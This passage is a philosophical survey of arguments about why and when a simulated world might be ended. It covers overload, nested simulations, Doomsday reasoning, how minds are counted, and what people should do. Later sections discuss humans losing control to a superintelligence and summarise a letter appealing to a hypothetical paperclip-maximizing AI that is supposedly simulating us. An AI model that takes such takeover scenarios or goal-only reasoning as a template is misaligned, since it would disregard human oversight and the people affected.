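If overload is a real danger, advanced civilisations might avoid running simulations at all. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, develops Greene's work into an argument for Bostrom's second branch. Its premise is that a civilisation cannot be sure it is in base reality. A civilisation that creates simulated people should expect them to create others, until computing power runs out or someone closer to base reality shuts down the chain to protect themselves. The civilisation could then die because of simulations it did not run itself. The paper argues that a civilisation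 makes itself safer by not running simulations, whatever others do, whereas a country that cuts emissions or disarms alone can lose by it. Humanity's carelessness about climate change and nuclear weapons therefore may not show that civilisations would run simulations despite the risk.

Turchin and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that at least some civilisations will accept the risk, and that those few might run enough simulations to outnumber the real worlds. A simulator can also keep the chain of nested simulations short by stopping each run before anyone inside can start their own, although it cannot know whether its own host will tolerate even one more level. If cautious simulators do this, the fear of overload makes simulations shorter as well as rarer.

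Resurrection simulations are the exception to the expected early death. The run still ends, but the host has moved everyone's mind into an afterlife. Simulating billions of people for a very long time would take a great deal of computing power, but Turchin and colleagues expect it to take less than an explosion of nested simulations would. The host could run the afterlife slowly, and minds might eventually merge. All of this depends on a kind host. Greene considers whether simulators might upload us to paradise and, for now, compares the idea to "speculative theology". By contrast, Turchin and colleagues consider games especially risky because the players might get bored and stop.

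### Whether finding out would end the simulation

Turchin and colleagues doubt that philosophising about simulations is enough to end one, because it may be impossible to model the 21st century without some people who do so. They think an undeniable glitch would be more serious. But a host who runs the same simulation many times can remove most errors early, so glitches should build up mainly in simulations that nobody is looking after. Bostrom adds that simulators could edit the memories of anybody who noticed an error, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene.

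There is some evidence that simulators tolerate awareness of the simulation. When Turchin and colleagues wrote in 2019, people had been discussing the simulation argument for about 20 years and the world had not ended. They admit that survivor bias makes this evidence weak. If a million simulations reached the point where people publish such arguments, and the simulators stopped all but a thousand, everybody in the remaining thousand could still look back on 20 years of harmless discussion. The record rules out only simulators who stop a simulation at the first sign of awareness, and it is little help in predicting what would happen if most people became convinced.

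In the discussion under *Our Reality*, one commenter argued that knowing we are in a simulation "destroys" it, so its owners might turn it off or delete people who come too close to finding out. Another replied that real civilisations on the verge of superintelligence would also contain influential people who reasonably but wrongly believed they were simulated. Since this belief could affect what AI they build, a simulator that wanted an accurate model would have to include it. The first commenter answered that this argument holds only if our civilisation has a counterpart in base reality, and that people who were sure they were simulated might try to escape instead.

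The reply is good when the belief is based on argument, since people in base reality could share that belief. It also covers a faulty experiment that convinces everyone. A real glitch is different because base reality has none. Miller and Turchin predict that glitches may be noticeable but won't influence which AI we build. They therefore expect that a friend who works at OpenAI would be less likely to notice or accept a glitch than a friend at a malaria charity.

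### Simulations inside simulations

Torres (2014), in *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, points out that a nested simulation is exposed to the risks of every level above it. If any simulation above ours ends, ours ends too. A war in the simulators' world could destroy the computer even if they never decided to stop the simulation. Because nested simulations multiply at each step down, Torres expects most of them to have many levels above them.

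If time ran at the same speed on every level, these risks would add up quickly. With 100 levels above us, each with a 1% chance of failing per year, our simulation would have a 63% chance of ending in any year. Turchin and colleagues conclude from our survival that we are probably not in a very long chain of simulations.

However, they also argue that simulated time usually runs faster than the simulators' time. They compare this to a novel that covers years of its characters' lives but takes one night to read, a speed-up of about a thousand. Suppose time runs 1,000 times faster at each step down and every level above us has a 1% risk of failure per year of its own time. One year on the level directly above is 1,000 of our years, so that level adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 to each of our years. The next level up adds 1 in 100 million, and the one above it 1 in 100 billion. The total stays at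 about 1 in 100,000 per year even if the chain is infinite. With a speed-up this large, our survival is no longer good evidence against a long chain.

The calculation depends on simulations running faster than the worlds that contain them. If each level ran at half the speed of the one above, the risk per year of our time would double with each level instead of shrinking. Running faster also takes more computing power per second, all of which base reality has to supply, so a finite computer could not support an infinite chain of ever-faster simulations. And a speed-up helps only with dangers that arise at some rate in the simulators' time, such as wars and power cuts. It doesn't help if the simulators stop the simulation when we build a superintelligence, because that date depends on our own history.

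Turchin and colleagues add that because simulated time runs fast, the end could be slow for those inside the simulation. Parts of a computer may go on calculating for a few milliseconds after the power goes off. At the same thousandfold speed-up per level, one millisecond would last about 12 days three levels down and about 32 years four levels down. They suggest that different parts of the simulated world might fail at different times, perhaps beginning with the stars.

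### The Doomsday Argument inside a simulation

Besides the causes of termination above, Turchin and colleagues use the Doomsday Argument, a way of estimating how long something will last from your position in its history. They apply it only to the simulation you are in, because you know your place in its history but not among all real and simulated histories. They say that if you are at a random moment in a simulation whose typical length is T, it will probably end about T/2 from now.

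"Simulation Typology and Termination Risks" suggests that a Fermi simulation might run from the beginning of the 20th century to the singularity, or about 150 years. The T/2 rule would then give us 75 more years. But a 150-year run that began in 1900 would end in 2050, 24 years after 2026. The T/2 rule is a reasonable estimate if you know the run's length but not how much of it has passed. If you also assume a starting date, you can calculate the remaining time directly.

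The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version of the argument, which Turchin and his coauthors cite, doesn't require knowing how long the simulation will run. If you are at a random point in the run, you have an even chance of being in the second half, where less time remains than has already passed. For a simulation that began in 1900, the median estimate in 2026 is therefore 126 more years. There is also a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of the run, which would leave between 126/39 and 126 × 39 years, or about 3 to 4,900. By the same rule, there is a 20% chance that the simulation lasts more than another 500 years.

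Gott's rule therefore makes an end within a few centuries likely but far from certain, and the result depends heavily on when the simulation is assumed to have started. If it covers 5,000 years of history, the median is another 5,000 years, but if it began yesterday, with false memories, it will probably end tomorrow. Turchin and colleagues point out that someone would first have to produce those memories, perhaps in an earlier simulation, but a simulator could do this once and reuse them in many short runs. Bostrom also argues that applying the Doomsday Argument to humanity is a mistake, because our situation doesn't meet some of its conditions.

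Turchin and colleagues' razor also favours short simulations, because they need less computing power. But longer runs contain more moments in which you might find yourself. With equal populations, a hundred ten-year runs contain as much experience as one 1,000-year run. You should therefore expect to be in a short simulation only if short ones outnumber long ones by more than the ratio of their lengths.

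### The 2025 prediction

Miller and Turchin later tied the end to an event instead of a number of years. In *Our Reality*, they consider a simulator that is an AI trying to learn what rivals it will meet. They predict that the simulation will end or reset after humans either lose control to a superintelligence or do something that prevents them from ever creating one. It might also end once humans guarantee that they will create only one particular type of superintelligence. In each case, the AI would have learned what it wanted to know.

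They call this prediction falsifiable, but people inside the simulation could in principle observe only its failure. If the simulation ended, nobody would be left to notice, and after a reset the inhabitants would presumably not remember the earlier run.

It would also be hard to show that the prediction had failed. If humans lost control to a superintelligence and survived, each further year would be evidence against the prediction, but Miller and Turchin set no deadline after which it would be wrong. If the superintelligence killed everyone, no human would be left to check. If humans tried to prevent superintelligence permanently, they could never be certain that they had succeeded, so the simulator might still be waiting to find out.

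## The disputed steps, and whether they should change what anyone does

If nobody inside a simulation can confirm a prediction about how it ends, the prediction is only as good as the reasoning behind it. That reasoning starts from what people observe about computers, evolution and the night sky, all of which a simulator may have invented.

### Reasoning about a world nobody has seen

Danila Medvedev's circularity objection was that simulated people can know nothing about their simulators' world. Turchin and colleagues answer with a thought experiment in which an apparently omniscient alien tells you that you are dreaming. By Medvedev's reasoning, you should ignore the alien, because you can't trust anything you learn in a dream. But you are dreaming whether or not the alien is real, because a real alien would be telling the truth and an unreal one would be part of your dream.

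This works only if a real alien would have to be right. An alien who merely appears omniscient could be lying or mistaken, and then you might be awake. Similarly, we might live in base reality and have misjudged what computers can do. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably in a simulation, because that is the most likely way for it to mislead us. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about simulation arguments, replies that we might just be wrong about how much computing a simulation takes. Older sceptical scenarios, such as being a brain in a vat, are also possible.

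Carlsmith also finds a confusion in Bostrom's answer to the circularity objection. Bostrom says that if we are not in a simulation, the evidence is sound and the argument goes through. But this half of the answer assumes that we are not in a simulation, so it can't raise the probability that we are. It defends Bostrom's claim that one of the three branches holds, without favouring the third.

Turchin and colleagues need more than that claim, because they are trying to work out who the simulators are, what the simulators want and how long they will keep the simulation running. They concede that the objection casts doubt on guesses about the simulators' computers and ethics, and their classification consists largely of such guesses. Medvedev's point therefore weakens the classification more than it weakens the simulation argument.

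One defence, from a commenter under *Our Reality*, is that the average simulation is "transparent" and distorts perhaps 1% of reality. By analogy, someone who found a shelf of science fiction from an alien world could learn a lot about that world. Each story changes one or two things, such as adding time travel or vampires, but keeps the sun and three-dimensional space. A feature picked at random from any story is therefore probably true of the alien world. The commenter accepts that entirely fake worlds are possible, but thinks the likely reasons for building simulations make them rare.

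Another participant doubted that anybody could prove such a thing. If intelligent creatures evolved inside a huge Game of Life and concluded that they lived in a simulation, they would be right, but they could not infer our physics from theirs. Stories also share unrealistic features because those features make good stories, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for simulations. The participant granted, however, that a rational agent building a simulation for practical use would want it to be accurate.

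The shelf argument works best for features that simulators have no reason to change. But a simulated person has one book rather than a shelf, and the features that matter here are among the most likely to be false. In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin suppose that most cosmic details are probably fake, because faking them saves computation, yet they also count the absence of visible aliens and our early place in the history of the universe as evidence for their hypothesis. If the simulator invented the sky, the absence of aliens in it is evidence about the real universe only if the simulator copied that feature.

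### Whether numbers make us simulated

If the evidence about computers is sound and simulated people vastly outnumber real ones, Bostrom's indifference principle implies that we are probably simulated. Carlsmith thinks this step contains two different arguments, and that the more familiar one fails.

The familiar argument is meant to show that you don't know whether you are one of the simulated people or one of the real ones. Carlsmith imagines ten people who wake up in white rooms, each with a different random number on one hand. The same sign in every room says that nine of them are simulated and one is real. If you believe the sign, you should be about 90% confident that you are simulated, because your number doesn't indicate which you are. Now suppose the sign adds that the nine simulated people are squid-people with tentacles and the real person is human. If you then see that you have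 human arms, you can conclude that you are the real person.

Carlsmith argues that our situation is closer to the squid case. When you picture the future, you start with the world you see, including the books on your shelf, and then add descendants who simulate their past. Those descendants will have lost any record of which books you owned, so none of their simulated people will see your bookshelf. The only person in this picture who sees it is therefore real.

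He doesn't think a bookshelf can settle the matter, and he prefers an argument that avoids the problem. It concerns prior probabilities, the ones you would assign to possible worlds before observing anything. Suppose a world has one real 21st century and nine simulated ones. Before you are born, somebody shows you a photograph of a bookshelf and asks which of the ten histories it will appear in. Nothing about the books suggests that they are real or simulated, so you give each history a probability of one tenth. When you are later born and see that shelf, you have learned nothing that favours the real history. So if you put 5% on living in the real history of such a world, you should put 45% on living in one of its nine simulated histories.

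Only this second kind of argument can support the idea that we are simulated by aliens who copy no real past. Most of the beings they simulate would see nothing like what we see, so we would know where we were on a map that begins with a real Earth. The argument from priors depends on whether humans are any more likely to exist as a real species than as an invented one. Carlsmith considers a similar case, in which humanity will simulate only squids. He compares it with worlds in which another animal simulates humans who wrongly expect to simulate squids, and he sees no strong reason to think those worlds much less likely. If he is right, the aliens' lack of human ancestors to copy matters less than one would expect.

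But the more the worlds differ, the harder it is to say which of them are equally likely. Carlsmith cites a standard puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a foot is one in two if you treat all side lengths as equally likely, one in four if you treat all face areas as equally likely, and one in eight if you do the same with volumes. Possible species raise the same difficulty. You could spread your probability over the species that evolution tends to produce or over those that a simulator might specify, and humans could be a far larger share of one group than of the other. This is the dilution problem again, and the argument from priors, which Carlsmith remains wary of, includes no way to measure the shares.

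Katja Grace doubts that there will be so many deceived minds. A future civilisation may need very few resources to simulate its history, but the same is true of astronomically many other things it could do, and it will have the resources for only a few. Running a brain takes about the same computation whether or not its owner is deceived, and Grace sees no reason why a civilisation would devote far more resources to deceived minds than to minds that know where they are. She guesses that, on average, minds that believe they are in a particular place are right at least a thousand times as often as they are wrong.

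One critic answered with a population example. Suppose that 10¹² people live before simulations become practical and 10¹⁸ minds live afterwards. If one in ten thousand of the later minds wrongly believes it lives in the earlier period, there are 10¹⁴ deceived minds. About 99% of all minds with that belief are then wrong, although almost all minds in history know which period they live in. Another commenter's example had the same ratio, with 100 simulated civilisations that wrongly believe they are real for each real one. Grace replied to that commenter that she was questioning exactly this hundredfold majority of deceived people.

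Her average doesn't settle the matter, because most minds could be right about where they are even if nearly all of those who seem to live in one small, heavily studied period are wrong. But that would require someone to have a reason to study the period so heavily, and she is right that simulations being easy to run isn't a reason. Fermi and singularity simulations are attempts to supply one.

Evidence that there are many simulations might even count against our being in one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Teru Thomas considers somebody who learns that a laboratory is running billions of simulations. Most simulations probably contain no simulations of their own, so this news could make it less likely that the person lives in a simulation. Bostrom likewise expects that most simulated civilisations never run simulations, because their simulators would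 stop them from using too much computing power.

The strength of this effect depends on how often simulators let simulated civilisations run simulations of their own. Suppose each real civilisation runs a million simulations and lets one in a thousand of them do so. Among civilisations that run simulations, the simulated ones still outnumber the real ones by at least a thousand to one. If each real civilisation lets only one in ten million do so, the real ones outnumber the simulated ones by about ten to one.

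### What to count

All these ratios give every mind the same weight. Turchin and colleagues question this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about the Ebborians, flat creatures that can be split into two thinner ones with identical thoughts, and then split again. A computer could in theory be split in a similar way, by dividing the electric charge that stores each piece of data. If each copy counts as one mind, splitting a computer that runs a mind doubles the number of minds without adding any computation. You could even regard the unsplit computer as two computers already, so the number of minds depends on whether you regard it as one or two.

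The slicing must stop when each copy uses the least energy that can perform the computation. Turchin and colleagues propose counting these smallest possible units, which makes a mind's measure proportional to the energy of the computation that produces it. In their example, each simulation is a million times more energy-efficient than a human brain, so each simulated mind has a millionth of a real mind's measure. If there are a billion simulated minds for each real one, their combined measure is 1,000 times the real mind's, and the odds of being simulated are 1,000 to 1 instead of a billion to 1.

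The proposal has an advantage in dealing with minds that appear by chance. A random fluctuation is more likely to produce a mind that uses little energy than one that uses as much as a brain, so low-energy minds might be very common, but the energy rule would count each of them for less.

However, the example fixes the number of simulations in advance, whereas a simulator with limited energy can run more of them if each uses less. If the simulator uses a total energy E on minds and each mind takes e, there are E/e minds. Each has weight e, so their total weight is E, whatever e is. If each mind took a millionth of the energy, there would be a million times as many minds, each with a millionth of the weight. This removes the razor's reason for expecting to be in a small, simple simulation, and only the total energy that simulators use on minds still matters.

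That total could still be large enough to make us probably simulated. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts. The sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A civilisation that spent a millionth of a sun-like star's output on simulated people would give them about 2.5 billion times the power that all our brains use.

The ranking of simulations by purpose changes more. Suppose a trillion tests of hostile AIs each use one unit of energy on simulated people, and one resurrection simulation with the same number of people as each test uses ten trillion. If you count runs, you are a trillion times more likely to be in one of the tests. If you count energy, you are ten times more likely to be in the resurrection simulation. A kind host's plan to make one resurrection simulation dominate by giving it more resources therefore works only if you count energy, although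 Turchin and colleagues otherwise rank simulations by counting runs.

The energy rule also has odd consequences. If surgeons replaced your neurons with more efficient parts that worked in the same way, you would notice nothing, but your measure would fall. Turchin and colleagues mention reversible computers, which might run a simulation forever on a finite amount of energy. If what counts is the energy used up, people could live ordinary lives on such a machine and have almost no measure. One commenter under *Our Reality* took a similar idea further, arguing that a mind simulated in little detail has so little reality that minds like ours are probably in physical bodies.

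Simulations that use little computing power may also contain no experiences. If so, you aren't in one of them, however many there are, because you have experiences. The razor makes this problem worse, because it implies that the most common simulations leave out everything the simulators don't need. In the discussion of Grace's essay, one participant asked why simulators would run even the minds in full, when chatbots can already pass for people.

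If consciousness comes with the computation, as Turchin and colleagues suggest, roughly simulated minds might have experiences too, but perhaps not ones like yours. To estimate your chance of being simulated, you would need to know how many simulated minds have experiences you could mistake for your own.

### Whether it should change what anyone does

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) advised anyone who might be in a simulation to care less about others and live more for today, other things being equal. He also advised them to try to take part in pivotal events, be entertaining and praiseworthy, and keep the famous people around them happy and interested in them. This makes sense if the simulators want entertainment, since they might keep an interesting simulation running for longer.

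In a March 2001 exchange with Hanson, Hal Finney objected that such advice depends too much on what the simulators want, and counted 21 "if"s in the paper. Mark Walker told Hanson that if the experimenters want subjects who don't know they are simulated, we should act as if we aren't. Hanson had suggested that if many people in the real history believed they were simulated, a simulation with too few believers might be the one with a problem.

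Later hypotheses support Finney. A commenter on *Our Reality* imagined simulators who test whether people are kind to weaker beings, in the hope that more powerful rivals will suspect they are being tested too. In that case you should care more about others, the reverse of Hanson's advice. If simulators instead concentrate their runs on moments when history could go either way, we would get more runs by keeping the outcome uncertain. One participant noted that steering the world reliably towards safe AI would then mean existing less. Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound, but that they are weak and other considerations partly outweigh them. He advises doing much the same as you would outside a simulation, including brushing your teeth and being kind to people and animals.

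In July 2025, Miller and Turchin, in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, wrote to the AI that they suspect of simulating us. They ask it to keep the simulation running and to improve human minds as far as it considers safe. Since they assume that it cares only about its own goal, they appeal to its interests. Their reasons include these:

- Humans might notice its blind spots. Researchers found that an AI with superhuman skill at the board game Go could blunder when they added one or two meaningless stones.
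- It could practise negotiating with us, and we could search its plans for weaknesses before real enemies do.
- If it might be in a simulation itself, treating us well could impress whoever is watching.
- Humans elsewhere who built a friendly AI might make paperclips in their own universe if they predicted that it would treat its simulated humans well. This is acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other.

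If the AI won't agree, Miller and Turchin ask it for a painless end and for one last chance to argue their case, with better minds and more facts.

The letter says that continuing the simulation would take negligible extra resources. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, which ranks overload as the most likely cause of termination. The AI could also build advisers and sparring partners for the purpose, so the letter needs to give a reason for preferring these particular humans.

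It is also unclear whether the letter would reach anybody. *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that simulators could react to being discovered only if they were monitoring us, and that they probably would be. But a reply defending the letter supposes that the AI runs trillions upon trillions of simulations and ignores almost all the details. The letter might then only slightly raise the odds that the AI learns of the request. A commenter added that any help would have to be historically insignificant, or the simulation could no longer be used to answer the question it was set up to answer. The AI could therefore grant favours only where journalists and scientists never look.

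Someone who accepts the letter's premises might have less to fear from being switched off than the letter suggests. Turchin and colleagues observe that if ten simulations contain exact copies of you and nine end, one copy survives. They leave open whether this counts as immortality, which depends on your view of personal identity and measure. The letter treats a related idea as a danger, because Miller and Turchin fear that if some branch of reality always preserves you, it may be one in which you suffer terribly.

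Another proposal is to delay the event that would end the simulation. One commenter suggested that if the simulator is waiting to see which superintelligence we build, we could prolong the simulation by pausing AI development. The pause would have to be temporary, because a permanent one would itself give the simulator its answer. But each simulated year takes computing power, so the simulator could abandon a stalled run, or skip the pause and give everyone false memories of it. Whether a pause would delay the end therefore depends on how long the simulator is willing to wait, which nobody knows.

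Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had posted an idea much like Miller and Turchin's but doesn't take it very seriously. He called it a big pile of assumptions and said he distrusts this kind of reasoning even in the best circumstances. He also thinks a simulation is most useful if it has the same physics as base reality, so our actions should be about the same whether we are simulated, real or both.

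Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, rejects the idea that you exist mainly wherever most of your copies are. He thinks your reality is whatever you should care about when making decisions, which for now is the physical world. Suppose there are a million simulated copies of you for each real one, and they all choose as you do. Your choice then determines what the real one does. If the real one can affect a future with trillions of people in it, that may matter more than anything in a million short simulations. Another commenter added that simulators would be unlikely to simulate you unless your decisions resembled real ones with large effects.

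Turchin and colleagues accept part of this. They compare a mind to the number 12, which is present wherever there are twelve apples or twelve matches. They think that if every possible mind exists, saying you are in a simulation is meaningful only if it helps you estimate the chance of glitches or other signs of the hosts.

A critic of Nesov's view replied that the difference is practical, because simulators might react to being discovered. If extinction in base reality is almost inevitable, even a small chance of escaping the simulation or negotiating with its owners could be worth more than trying to prevent extinction. The critic added that aliens may be simulating a civilisation that never existed. In that case, your decisions can't guide a real version of you, and what matters is which conclusions you want the simulators to draw from watching you. The critic admitted not knowing what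 those should be.
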